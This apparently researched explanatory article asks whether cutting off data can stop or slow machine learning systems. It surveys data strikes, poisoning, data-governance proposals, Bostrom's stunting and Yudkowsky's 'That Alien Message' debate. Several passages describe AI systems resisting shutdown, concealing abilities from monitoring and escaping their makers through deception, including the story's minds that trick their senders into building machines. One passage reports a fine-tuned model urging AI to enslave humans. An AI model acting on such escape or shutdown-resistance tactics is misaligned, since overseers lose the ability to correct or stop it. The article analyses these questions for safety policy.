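# Whether cutting off data can reliably stop or contain a machine learning system

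## Where data enters a machine learning system

In machine learning, a program adjusts its internal numbers to fit a set of examples, called data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Chatbots, translation services, social media feeds and driverless taxis all depend on machine learning. Developers need huge amounts of data to build these systems.

Because machine learning systems depend on data, some writers argue that whoever controls the data controls the systems, and could stop a dangerous one by cutting its supply. Others answer that a finished system can run without new data, that people can copy it, and that a capable one may resist shutdown. Still others argue that developers should keep dangerous material out of the data before they train anything. People who hold these views can easily misunderstand each other, because data enters a machine learning system at several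 points and serves a different purpose at each.

### Training and running

A machine learning model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. In a neural network, the usual kind of model today, layers of simple units pass signals to one another. Each weight sets the strength of one connection between units, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Training uses data to set the weights. Running the model, called inference, means giving it an input and computing the output.

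Take a language model, the kind behind chatbots. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program measures how badly the prediction fitted the real text:

L(w) = −Σ log p_w(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here w stands for the weights, x_t for the token at position t, and p_w for the probability that the model gave it. The loss L is small when the model gave the real text a high probability. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

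w ← w − η∇L(w)

The symbol η is a small step size, and ∇L(w) lists how steeply the loss changes with each weight. Practical training methods refine this rule, but the principle is the same, and the program repeats the step until it has worked through trillions of tokens. Then the developers save w as a file. From that point the model computes

output = f(w, x)

where x is whatever input it receives. The training data does not appear in this formula. It shaped w, and no later step of the computation reads it again.

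*K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, gives an unusually full record of the process, describing six language models and the data behind them. The released training data takes up 21.6 terabytes. The final weights of the 7B model take up 18 gigabytes, about 1,200 times less, and would fit on a USB stick.

### The points of entry

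Most of the data arrives during pretraining, the first and largest stage, which gives a model most of its knowledge. For leading models, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. *K2-Horizon* describes a 7B model pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the Abu Dhabi team's pretraining data were synthetic, meaning that models produced them. The team followed pretraining with a shorter stage of the same kind of training on more carefully chosen text.

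Fine-tuning comes later and uses less data. For the 7B model, the team used 250 billion tokens of demonstrations, a little over one percent of the pretraining amount. Developers also fine-tune by trial and error. The model attempts a task in a test environment, such as a search engine or a simulated user, a checking program scores the result, and training makes successful behavior more likely. Part of the data comes from the model's own attempts, and that part has no outside supplier to cut off. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, pointed out in a 2024 report that anyone who holds a model's weights, not only the original developer, can fine-tune them on new data with far less computing power than training a model from scratch requires.

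Once the model runs, it needs live input, such as a typed question, a sensor reading or a record of what a customer just clicked. Some live input comes from sources that developers attach to the model. Many chatbots can search the web or look up documents in a database, and a database of recent facts keeps their answers current without another round of pretraining. An AI agent, a model that developers have equipped to pursue a goal over many steps, may also have a web browser, a memory and a computer. An agent generates some of its own live input, for example when it runs a program, reads the error message and continues from there.

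The last point of entry is periodic retraining, which matters most for recommenders, the systems that choose which videos, products or advertisements a person sees. *CS3* (2026), a paper on one recommender, describes the practice as widely adopted in the industry. A company logs what users do with the items on their screens, trains on the logs, and sends updated weights to the live service at intervals. *Monolith* (2022), by Liu, Zou and colleagues at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, describes a recommender that updates the weights for individual users and items every few minutes and the rest once a day. They explain that a user's interests can change within a minute, while patterns in language and images barely change over centuries. The faster a system's subject changes, the sooner fixed weights suffer from drift, the gradual mismatch between a model and the world.

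Live input and training data are easy to confuse because the same click can serve as both. Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) separated them in *X-split Argus* by freezing the weights of an advertising recommender while still refreshing its record of each user's behavior. The model kept ranking advertisements, but its advantage over the company's existing system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day.

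### Four ways to cut off data

"Cutting off the data" can mean any of four acts. The formula above helps to tell them apart.

Withholding removes material before training, so that it never influences w. This is usually called data filtering when developers do it by selecting what goes into the training set. Ending the supply of new training data leaves the present w unchanged but prevents a better or more current one. Cutting live input removes all or part of x. Deletion erases the training data after w already exists, so it changes nothing in a running model. If every copy of those 21.6 terabytes vanished, the 18-gigabyte file would still produce exactly the same answers. Removing something from the weights requires a separate operation called unlearning.

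Shutting down the computation differs from cutting off data because the processor stops evaluating f whether or not data is available. An operator does this by ending a program, closing access to a server or switching off the power.

| | Recommender retrained daily | Language model on a laptop | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Shapes the next update | Too late for this copy | Too late for the version on the road |
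| Ending the supply of training data | Keeps ranking, with slowly falling accuracy | No change in the model | Keeps driving on its present weights |
| Cutting live input | Worse rankings, or none if requests stop | Idle until somebody types | No view of the road |
| Deletion | No change until the next retraining | No change | No change |
| Shutting down the computation | Stops the service | Stops this copy only | Stops the driver, possibly in traffic |

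The recommender is the most favorable case for control through data, since its operators feed it new data every day. Ploshkin and colleagues fine-tune theirs daily on the most recent three days of results. Even so, a partial cut in live input may do little damage. A version of their model that received a user's last 8 actions directly, instead of the last 256, did only about 0.3 percent worse on their measure of prediction error, though it still had a compressed summary of older behavior.

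Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight language model and run it without anything further from its developer. The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's computers, and customers reach it over a network. A downloaded model can run on ordinary hardware. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, includes a table with March 2026 prices that lists the 9-billion-weight model Qwen 3.5-9B as needing about 6 gigabytes of memory and running on a £2,199 laptop. The only live input a downloaded model requires is a question from its owner, so only the owner can cut that input off.

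Much larger models can also run on a laptop, but very slowly. Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, ran a model with roughly 750 billion weights on a MacBook Air by keeping most of the weights on disk and loading them as needed. It produced between 0.21 and 0.72 tokens per second. Heavy use of a model that size still requires bigger machines, which are easier for an authority to find.

The robotaxi depends on live input more than either of the others, and it collects that input itself. The American operator Waymo reports in *A look under our trunk* (2026) that its cars make their driving decisions entirely on board, within milliseconds, using cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar. The newest version has 13 cameras. Two computers share the work, and if one fails the other takes over. The car would still have the data it steers by if its network connection were cut. Blocking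 its sensors would remove that data, but it would also leave a moving vehicle with passengers inside unable to detect its surroundings.

### The stopping claim and the slowing claim

The idea that controlling data means controlling AI contains two claims of very different strength. The stopping claim is that cutting off the data supply stops a system that is already trained and running. The slowing claim is that controlling data slows or shapes what future systems can do.

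Evidence for the slowing claim is not evidence for the stopping claim. If a publisher keeps its archive out of the next model's training set and that model is weaker as a result, this supports the slowing claim, but every existing model runs as before. Experiments on data filtering bear on the slowing claim in the same way. Evidence for the stopping claim would be a case in which a trained system halts because data no longer reaches it.

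Engineers deliberately build some machines to stop when data stops arriving. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, for example, requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if they receive no validation signal within a specified time. The weights of a language model contain no such mechanism. A provider can add one to the software around a hosted model, but a person who has downloaded the weights can run them with software that leaves it out. Whether cutting off data stops a system therefore depends partly on the system's design, and the method is least reliable when users control that design.

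### What "reliable" has to mean

A mechanism that works only on some systems, some of the time, may still be worth having, but one that people intend to rely on when a system turns dangerous must meet a higher standard. The rules for ordinary machines are a sensible place to start. The European Union's regulation requires an emergency stop to be available at all times and to "stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". The regulation also treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, never as a substitute for them, and proposals for AI would do well to follow this approach.

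For AI, a reliable mechanism has to meet four conditions. One is that it must work before the harm it is supposed to prevent occurs. That may mean within a fraction of a second for a car, and perhaps within hours for a recommender that spreads harmful videos. A loss of accuracy that builds up over days or months is too slow for both.

A cutoff must also reach every copy of the system. Where machines work together, the regulation requires stop controls that can halt all related equipment that could be dangerous if left running. This is much harder with software, because it is easy to copy and copying leaves the original in place. NTIA concluded that developers who publish a model's weights cannot rescind access to them. It gave the example of the French company Mistral, which released a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that lets users pass files directly to one another and that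 no single party controls.

The mechanism must also do no grave harm itself. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk AI system to a halt "in a safe state". The safe state matters as much as the button, because a robotaxi that loses its sensor data at speed is not in a safe state, and neither is a hospital or power grid that loses a system it depends on without warning.

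The remaining condition is that the mechanism holds against a capable system that might notice the attempt and work around it. Machinery law already requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious interference by outsiders, but with AI the interference could come from the machine itself. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July and that is not law, would permit a government shutdown order for incidents including sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down and a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from monitoring.

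The bill would require providers to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut the system down, and to preserve the weights after an order. The government would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and could consider requiring a move to a backup system or an earlier version. All of these measures act on computation, access or the model's abilities, and none on the supply of training data. The bill would apply only to large commercial providers of hosted services, so it would not cover a person with a downloaded model on a laptop.

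## The case for controlling AI through its data

Some people regard data as the best place to intervene, a view not reflected in the *AI Kill Switch Act*. Their reason is that data did so much to make modern AI possible. Neural networks existed in the 1990s, but with the data then available they could not match people at most tasks. They began to do so once companies had faster computers and far more data, much of it personal. If accumulating data produced these breakthroughs, then laws on who may accumulate it offer some control over future ones.

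This argument developed partly in opposition to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might become powerful enough to decide humanity's future. An early objection from within machine learning was that Bostrom had overlooked data. A system that predicts people's behavior from huge numbers of personal records can affect their lives without being smarter than they are, and rules on data can already be applied to such systems. The objection concerns how AI develops, so it supports only the slowing claim.

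### Benthall's argument about self-improvement

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used a mathematical model to argue that a machine cannot become much better at prediction just by rewriting itself. The argument starts from Bostrom's own account of how intelligence grows:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I stands for intelligence and t for time. O is the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is the system's resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. A system that helps to improve itself adds to the effort, so Benthall sets O = αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β that of outside researchers. If R is a constant k, then

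dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

and intelligence grows exponentially, because each improvement makes the next one come faster. This is the "intelligence explosion" that worries Bostrom.

Benthall then supposes that improvement gets harder as a system gets smarter, perhaps because it finds the easy improvements first. If R = γI + δ, the equation becomes

dI/dt = (αI + β) / (γI + δ)

As I grows, β and δ matter less, and the rate settles near α/γ. The system still improves, but at a steady pace.

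Which equation applies depends on how hard improvement really is, so Benthall examines one ability in detail. Prediction is a natural choice, since hacking a network or manipulating a person requires predicting how the target will respond. An ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D)

Bayes' theorem starts with the prior, P(H), which is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data. It multiplies this by P(D|H), the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and divides by P(D), the overall probability of the data. The result is the probability of the hypothesis given the data.

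Benthall finds four ways a system could improve its predictions. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from a better prior, but the prior is by definition whatever the system assumes before it learns anything, so it has no evidence for choosing a better one. The fourth way is to get more data, for which Benthall finds no upper bound. New data has to come from outside the system, because it must interact with the thing it is trying to predict. An unrepresentative sample can make predictions worse.

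Benthall calls this "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, but concludes from it that the regulators of computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms. This is again a claim about slowing AI progress, because in Benthall's model a system cut off from new data eventually stops getting better at prediction but keeps the abilities it has.

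Benthall posted *Don't Fear the Reaper* on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI risk, and the discussion there exposed weaknesses in the paper. One commenter objected that a limit on self-improvement offers no protection if it lies far above human ability. Another observed that evolution produced the mathematician John von Neumann with a brain that used about as much power as a light bulb, and that a machine could use a thousand times as much. A more sympathetic reader agreed that resistance to self-improvement must eventually rise, but added that mold in a refrigerator and a nuclear explosion also level off eventually.

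The mathematics also supports Benthall less than it appears to. Steady growth requires R to rise at least in proportion to I over the relevant range, and one commenter complained that Benthall gives little support for this. If R rose only with the square root of I, intelligence would grow roughly with the square of time, which is slower than an explosion but still accelerating.

The same commenter rejected Benthall's treatment of priors, because a system can learn good starting assumptions from experience or refine them without new data. The commenter partly agreed with Benthall about data, and thought that strict limits on access to it would probably slow an intelligence explosion. But the internet would give a system far more data than it could process in any reasonable time, so the limits would have to take effect before the system or its developer had a large store of data. Another reader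 doubted that regulators could restrict computing and storage without obstructing online games and corporate IT departments, or that they could bind other governments.

### Starving AI of personal data

William Davidow, who once ran Intel's microprocessor division, and the journalist Michael Malone argued more bluntly for restricting data in *Don't Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American in 2020. They wanted to put AI on an "extreme diet" by limiting the personal information it consumes.

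Davidow and Malone worried most about what they called algorithmic prisons, automated decisions that keep people from getting a loan, an apartment or a job, often without their knowledge. They doubted that a legal right to an explanation would help much, because the systems change constantly and a remedy for one version may not fit the next.

Under their plan, a company called an information fiduciary would hold each person's data on that person's behalf, much as a bank keeps a safe deposit box. A loan applicant would release the relevant records to the lender for that one decision. A government agency hunting a terrorist would need a search warrant.

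The plan would restrict data at two points. A lender would need an applicant's permission before running their data through its model, and the single-use rule would keep the records out of the next training set. But the lender could still use its existing model to score everyone who applied, and people who need a loan are in a poor position to refuse permission. The plan would do even less about a model trained on computer code or scientific papers. Davidow and Malone, who do not promise to stop AI, expect it to become "much less intrusive and powerful" while still helping with medicine and traffic.

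Eric Holloway, a computer engineer, replied to Scientific American in Mind Matters' *No, Scientific American, Don't Starve AI!*. Holloway thought the real problem was that a few powerful organizations hold the data, and saw no way to stop them from collecting it, because digital technology makes data easy to capture, people value the free services they get for it, and few people act against a harm they cannot see. Yet Holloway also held that AI needs people: "Information is the fuel that powers AI, and only humans can create this information."

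These two positions fit together badly as a case for control. To bargain over information that only they can create, people would have to be able to withhold it, and Holloway thinks they mostly cannot. The second position is also hard to reconcile with current practice, since K2-Horizon's pretraining data includes roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Holloway could reply that those tokens only rearrange what people wrote.

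### Data strikes

In a data strike, users withhold or delete their data together to try to make a company's models worse and give it a reason to negotiate. Unlike boycotters, strikers can keep using the service, for example by browsing privately and leaving no ratings.

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated data strikes against a movie recommender. They used MovieLens, a public collection of ratings from one to five stars. The smaller version they tested has 1 million ratings of 3,706 movies by 6,040 users, and the larger has 20 million ratings. Their recommender learns a short list of numbers for each user and each movie, and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match.

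In each run they picked strikers at random, trained the recommender without the strikers' ratings, and tested it on ratings held out from training. They repeated this 250 times for each strike size on the smaller dataset and 40 times on the larger. Strikers still got recommendations, but only a generic list of movies ranked by average rating. In a parallel set of runs, the same users boycotted the service by leaving it altogether.

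To compare strikes with boycotts, the researchers devised a measure called surfaced hits:

surfaced hits = Σ h_u / Σ n_u

For each user u, n_u is the number of test movies the user rated four stars or higher. The recommender ranks all of that user's test movies, and h_u is the number of these favorites that land in the top n_u places. If a user has ten favorites and eight of them land in the top ten, that user adds 8 to the upper sum and 10 to the lower. A boycotter adds nothing to the upper sum but still adds n_u to the lower.

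With everyone's data, the recommender surfaced 77.4 percent of hits on the smaller dataset. A boycott by 30 percent of users cut this to 53.9 percent, while a strike by the same share cut it only to 76.7 percent. Nearly all of the boycott's effect comes from losing 30 percent of the hits, which would by itself bring 77.4 percent down to about 54.

The strike lowered the score only slightly, but it erased half the benefit of personalization on this measure, because the generic list scored only 1.4 points below the full recommender. A strike by 37.5 percent of users lowered performance to the level of a method from 1999. Small differences of this kind can be worth a lot of money. Vincent and colleagues cite figures from Netflix that put the revenue from personalization at $1 billion.

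The larger dataset held up better:

| Strike by 30 percent of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | about 1,800 | about 41,400 |
| Benefit of personalization lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit of personalization lost, non-strikers only | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the dataset of 20 million ratings, the remaining users' ratings already showed most of the patterns in the strikers' tastes. It took a strike by 77 percent of users to hurt non-strikers as much as on the smaller dataset. Most of the 37 percent loss fell on the strikers, who made up 30 percent of users and lost personalization completely. A strike on a large service therefore works mainly by denying the recommender the information it needs to serve the strikers, and other users barely notice.

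Strikers can have more effect if they share a taste. When half of the women in the smaller dataset went on strike, hits fell by 0.38 percent for the other women and by 0.09 percent for men. A strike by half of the horror fans hurt the remaining fans about seven times as much as it hurt other users. These losses were still small, however, and the remaining horror fans lost only about 0.25 percent of their hits. A strike by artists even made recommendations slightly better for other artists.

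A real strike would be harder to carry out. The researchers treated 30 percent as a realistic turnout because surveys in Europe and the United States had found that 28 to 35 percent of consumers had chosen or avoided a product for political reasons. Joining a coordinated strike against one company is a much bigger commitment. At Netflix, 30 percent meant about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*. "Collective action is really hard," the computer scientist Ali Alkhatib said in MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021). Alkhatib pointed out that people who use a search engine for five seconds hardly see themselves as part of a lasting community.

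### Poisoning data and giving it to rivals

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines data leverage as the power that people gain because a company's technology depends on their data. It describes how users can put pressure on a company by withholding their data (a data strike), feeding its system misleading data (data poisoning) or giving their data to a competitor (conscious data contribution).

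Poisoning can be as simple as playing pop music to an empty room so that a streaming service misjudges the listener's taste. Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoning 3 percent of the training set, or even less than 1 percent, noticeably changed a model's behavior. But companies have strong reasons to look for poisoned data, and once they find and delete it, the attack has no more effect than a data strike. Poisoning may also be illegal, and it can harm people who depend on the system, such as patients whose doctors use it.

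Diminishing returns weaken data strikes, but they help people who give their data to a competitor. The first data a model receives improves it a great deal, and later data improves it less and less. A company with billions of users may therefore lose little when a few million leave, while a small rival could gain a lot from them. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that 20 percent of a system's users could bring a competitor to about 80 percent of its best possible performance. Giving data to a competitor may persuade a company to change its practices, but it also adds another capable system to the world. People who want less AI, and not just better-behaved companies, would therefore be working against their own goal.

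Strikes that rely on deletion also depend on the company retraining its model without the deleted data. The 2019 simulation assumed that the company would do this, but a company could instead delete the strikers' ratings and keep the weights it had already learned from them. Vincent and colleagues call this data laundering. To prevent it, strikers would need a law that covers the model as well as the ratings.

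Smart (2021) comes closest to claiming that cutting off data stops a system, writing in *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* that "Machine learning systems run on data." But Smart distinguishes the data used to train a model from the data a finished model receives, and never suggests that a system shuts down when users withhold either. The paper is about how people can resist surveillance, for example with glasses, designed by researchers, that can fool facial recognition. The glasses corrupt the live input about one person, while the system continues to identify everyone else. Partly for this reason, Smart thinks policy is often a more satisfactory answer, since a ban on certain uses of facial recognition would make the glasses unnecessary.

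None of the other advocates of data control discussed so far claims that cutting off data can stop a system either. Benthall wants to limit how fast systems improve, Davidow and Malone want to limit the information those systems hold about people, and the strike researchers want to win concessions from the companies that run the systems.

### Rules on data for the most advanced models

Since 2024, several researchers have proposed that governments use data to oversee the most capable models. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, look for control points along the whole supply chain, from the people who produce data to the companies that sell it and the developers who train on it. They make five main recommendations:

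- Producers could plant canary tokens, distinctive strings of text that later reveal whether a model has trained on their material.
- Developers could filter malicious content out of their training sets.
- Developers and data vendors would have to report on their datasets.
- Holders of valuable datasets, and of the programs that generate data, would have to secure them better.
- Vendors would have to check who their customers are, as banks do.

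These measures would help governments notice when a developer is scaling up quickly or training a model for something dangerous, and would make both harder. They would not affect a model that already exists. Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge that data is hard to control. People can copy it easily, one person's use does not prevent another's, and models can increasingly produce it. Thakur and Hausenloy, two of the three, later warned in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that synthetic data could weaken rules on both data and computing power.

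A second proposal responds to the many AI rules that single out models by their size or by the computation used to train them. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue that such thresholds miss smaller models that become just as capable when given the right data. They compare two models on a standard test of picking out objects in images from a written description. Google's PaliGemma has 3 billion weights and scores 73.4, while UniLSeg has 170 million, about one-eighteenth as many, and scores 81.7.

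The comparison shows that size is a poor guide to ability on a particular task. It does not show that data made the difference, because the two models also differ in design. Still, Gupta and colleagues usefully count as data everything a model is exposed to, including documents it retrieves while running. They want regulators to assess the risk of a model, its data and its intended use together. A small model with access to a dangerous dataset could then face stricter rules than a large one without it.

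If a small, specialized dataset is enough to make a model dangerous, restricting access to it could prevent harm. But a small dataset is easy to copy and hide, and regulators would have to find every copy.

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) calls on governments to "govern the data before the model" by deciding in advance what data developers may accumulate and train on, and for what purposes. Under their safety policies, developers mostly test a finished model and add safeguards if it proves too capable. Singhal argues that by then the people who chose its data have already settled much of how it behaves. China already requires training data to come from lawful sources, and the European Union requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. Singhal objects that such rules leave regulators relying on developers' own accounts of their data.

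Singhal would combine several kinds of evidence to check compliance independently. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that outsiders can detect it, but this does not reveal what data was used. Canary tokens can provide some of that information, as can dataset inference, a statistical test of whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. Both give auditors some evidence, but neither proves that a developer followed the rules. National authorities would handle violations through oversight and licensing.

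Oversight could miss even Singhal's main example. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a narrow dataset of insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated questions and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Singhal sees this as a reason to govern data, because a narrow dataset overrode the safeguards that the developer had trained into the model. But such fine-tuning takes little computing power, so an authority watching for training runs on the scale of leading models would miss it. An auditor could still test the model for traces of the dataset, but only if they knew which dataset to look for.

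## The case that control over data is not enough

Most advocates of data control hope to slow or shape AI. Critics make four claims in reply, only some of which count against that modest hope. They argue that a trained system keeps what it has learned, that data and weights are easy to copy, that a capable system can infer a great deal from very little, and that such a system may have reason to prevent people from switching it off.

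| Premise | Effect on the stopping claim | Effect on the slowing claim |
|---|---|---|
| A trained system keeps what it learned | Defeats it for any cut in training data | None, since the next system still has to learn |
| Data and weights are cheap to copy | A cutoff has to reach every copy of the weights | Developers may find withheld data elsewhere |
| A capable system infers much from little | A partial cut in live input may not disable it | Hints may remain after a fact is gone |
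| It may have reason to prevent its shutdown | It may work around the cutoff | Little, unless it can also gather data for itself |

Most versions of the claim that cutting off data can stop a machine learning system fail because a trained model no longer needs its training data. Cutting off live input does not stop a downloaded model either, because its owner supplies that input. This is true of a small model on a laptop as well as a superintelligence, so the claim fails for open-weight models even if superintelligence is far-fetched.

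Copying weakens the claim that restricting data slows a system, but mainly for data that somebody has already published or leaked. The objection that a model can infer missing facts is more fundamental because, if it is right, removing a fact from the training data may fail even when the removal is complete.

The claim about shutdown is the most disputed. It rests on the idea that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on. *Superintelligence 13*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, quotes two doubters. Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book, thought Bostrom had neglected simple ways to turn a system off, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly found it very hard to imagine an AI locking its makers out, since engineers have little reason to build a program that nobody can alter. Clegg's remedy cuts off power, though, so even if it works,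 it doesn't show that cutting off data can stop a system.

Developers now plan for models that resist control. Google DeepMind's safety framework, which Singhal quotes, covers models that "might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut down their operations". Singhal objects that a model does nothing until someone prompts it, deploys it or gives it a goal. That is true, but people routinely give AI agents goals and tools, and it is still unclear whether those agents would resist control.

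### Stunting

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a method called stunting, which limits a system's intellectual faculties or its access to information. A developer could run the system on slow hardware, give it little memory, or restrict the information it receives.

It is hard to choose how much to stunt a system. A lightly stunted system might still be able to work out how to make itself more intelligent, while a heavily stunted one is safe but is just ordinary software. Bostrom thinks this uselessness is also a safety problem, because it leaves other developers' systems unchanged, and one of them could set off an intelligence explosion a little later. The reading-group guide compares such methods to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for a real solution. It adds that this view may be too pessimistic, since a restrained AI might be almost as useful as an unrestrained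 one.

Bostrom doubts that a superintelligence would be safe even if it had no sensors and knew only facts about petroleum engineering or peptide chemistry. Any fact can bear on any subject, given the right background knowledge. A peptide chemistry database also reflects which instruments chemists have, how people manufacture them, and what scientists consider worth recording. The system could also learn something by examining its own design. Bostrom concludes that relying on withholding information as the main check would be unwise, but that some forms of stunting could be useful during development, to slow a system's growth so that its makers can test it at each level.

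One participant in the reading group proposed something close to modern data filtering. The AI would have a list of forbidden subjects, including weapons, genetics and chip design, and a censor would keep it from seeing any program code. Another participant doubted that this could work, because understanding that kind of structure is probably part of general intelligence. Even the proposer expected that a moderately superintelligent AI would learn hacking within several weeks of escaping onto the internet. That estimate supports the claim that cutting off data can slow an AI, but not the claim that it can stop one.

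Bostrom's dilemma applies most strongly to a system that must be both superintelligent and harmless, and less to a developer who wants to remove one dangerous skill from a model and keep the others. Experiments on withheld skills are needed to find out whether that is possible, because the argument from superintelligence can't settle it.

### That Alien Message

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used a short story to argue that a sufficiently capable mind needs very little data. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to change at a rate of one per second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People read the pattern as binary digits. The changes stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 digits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 points, with 32 digits for each point.

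Scientists spend ten years on this picture and narrow the explanations to two. When a second picture begins to arrive, its first 128 digits are enough to favor the theory that the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space. The third picture forces a major correction to their laws of motion, and by the fifth their predictions are almost exactly right. Eventually they work out that their universe is a simulation and that the beings running it are not very bright. They study the senders' psychology, persuade them to grant access to their internet, and trick one of them into mixing vials that produce microscopic machines. The escape takes three days of the senders' time, which is half a billion years for the humans.

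The humans in the story represent an AI, and the senders represent the people who built it. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence that reasoned perfectly by Bayes' rule and watched a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer. Each additional bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. To pick one hypothesis out of N equally likely ones therefore takes at least

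n = log₂ N

bits on average. Twenty well-chosen bits are enough to single out one hypothesis in about a million, and the first picture in the story contains more than four million bits. Many of those bits repeat one another, which reduces what they can reveal, but the limit is still far above anything people achieve. Yudkowsky's complaint is that people hear "limited" and assume that the limit must be somewhere near human ability.

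The story supports the case against data control less than it first seems to, because the restriction on data fails when the senders themselves lift it. While the humans can only watch, they learn physics but do not escape. They escape after the senders teach them to reply and then let them onto the network, where they read the senders' physics papers and learn from experiments the senders have already done.

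### The falling apple

titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal grants that a few frames reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its center shift more than those near its edge, and this suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame reveals that its speed is changing.

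Suppose the apple has fallen by the distances y₁, y₂ and y₃ in three frames, with a time Δt between them. Its acceleration is

a = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / Δt²

At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 0.54 centimeters by the second and 2.18 centimeters by the third. These distances give an acceleration of 9.8 meters per second squared, the value near the Earth's surface. A system without the frame rate or the apple's size could find the acceleration only in terms of pixels and frames. More frames would confirm that the acceleration is constant, but titotal questions what a twenty-first would add to the first twenty.

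A constant acceleration fits many theories. The ground might push or pull on everything equally. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Objects might respond to a hidden property like electric charge, or they might speed up unless something stops them. Newton's theory, in which masses attract each other, also fits. But it is not the simplest explanation to a mind that has seen only an apple, because it requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, with its center millions of times farther away than anything in the picture.

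Two apples falling side by side would even seem to count against Newton, because they do not visibly move toward each other. Newton's formula for the force between them is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is the gravitational constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and r is the distance between them. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a meter apart, F is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Each apple would accelerate at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ meters per second squared and move little more than a billionth of a meter in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, which does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times as much force. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, it took a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

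The webcam also could not show whether gravity weakens with the square of distance or in some other way, because raising an apple by one meter changes the Earth's pull on it by about three parts in ten million. General relativity would be even harder to infer. Physicists accepted it over Newton's theory because of tiny discrepancies in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the sun, which they photographed during an eclipse.

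titotal then reveals that the apple and the grass pictured in the post are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. A system that deduced general relativity from those images would be wrong about the world that produced them.

Bayes' rule shows what is at stake. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and the same data D,

P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

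If both hypotheses predict the same frames, the first ratio on the right equals 1, so the data doesn't change how likely they are relative to each other, however intelligent the system is. Only different data, or a prior reason to prefer one hypothesis, can separate them.

titotal attacks a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky wrote that the system would have general relativity under consideration, while titotal takes this to mean that it would assign the theory a fairly high probability. The weaker claim survives, because a mind that had explored enough mathematics might well list Einstein's equations among the candidates. A defender could add that those equations agree with Newton's for a falling apple, so the footage does not count against them. But listing a theory is very different from knowing that it is true, and anyone planning to build something needs to know. Yudkowsky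 also concedes that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation, so the two writers differ less about principle than about how much ordinary footage contains.

Defenders of Yudkowsky had earlier pointed to real machines. *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* is a LessWrong post about programs that found scientific laws in data. In the discussion of the post, one participant argued that if narrow programs can do simple deductions far better than people, a superintelligence is more likely to manage hard ones. Someone in the discussion also acknowledged that air resistance would make the task harder for a machine developed at Cornell University. This is the same difficulty titotal raised, since somebody has to separate the effect of interest from everything else.

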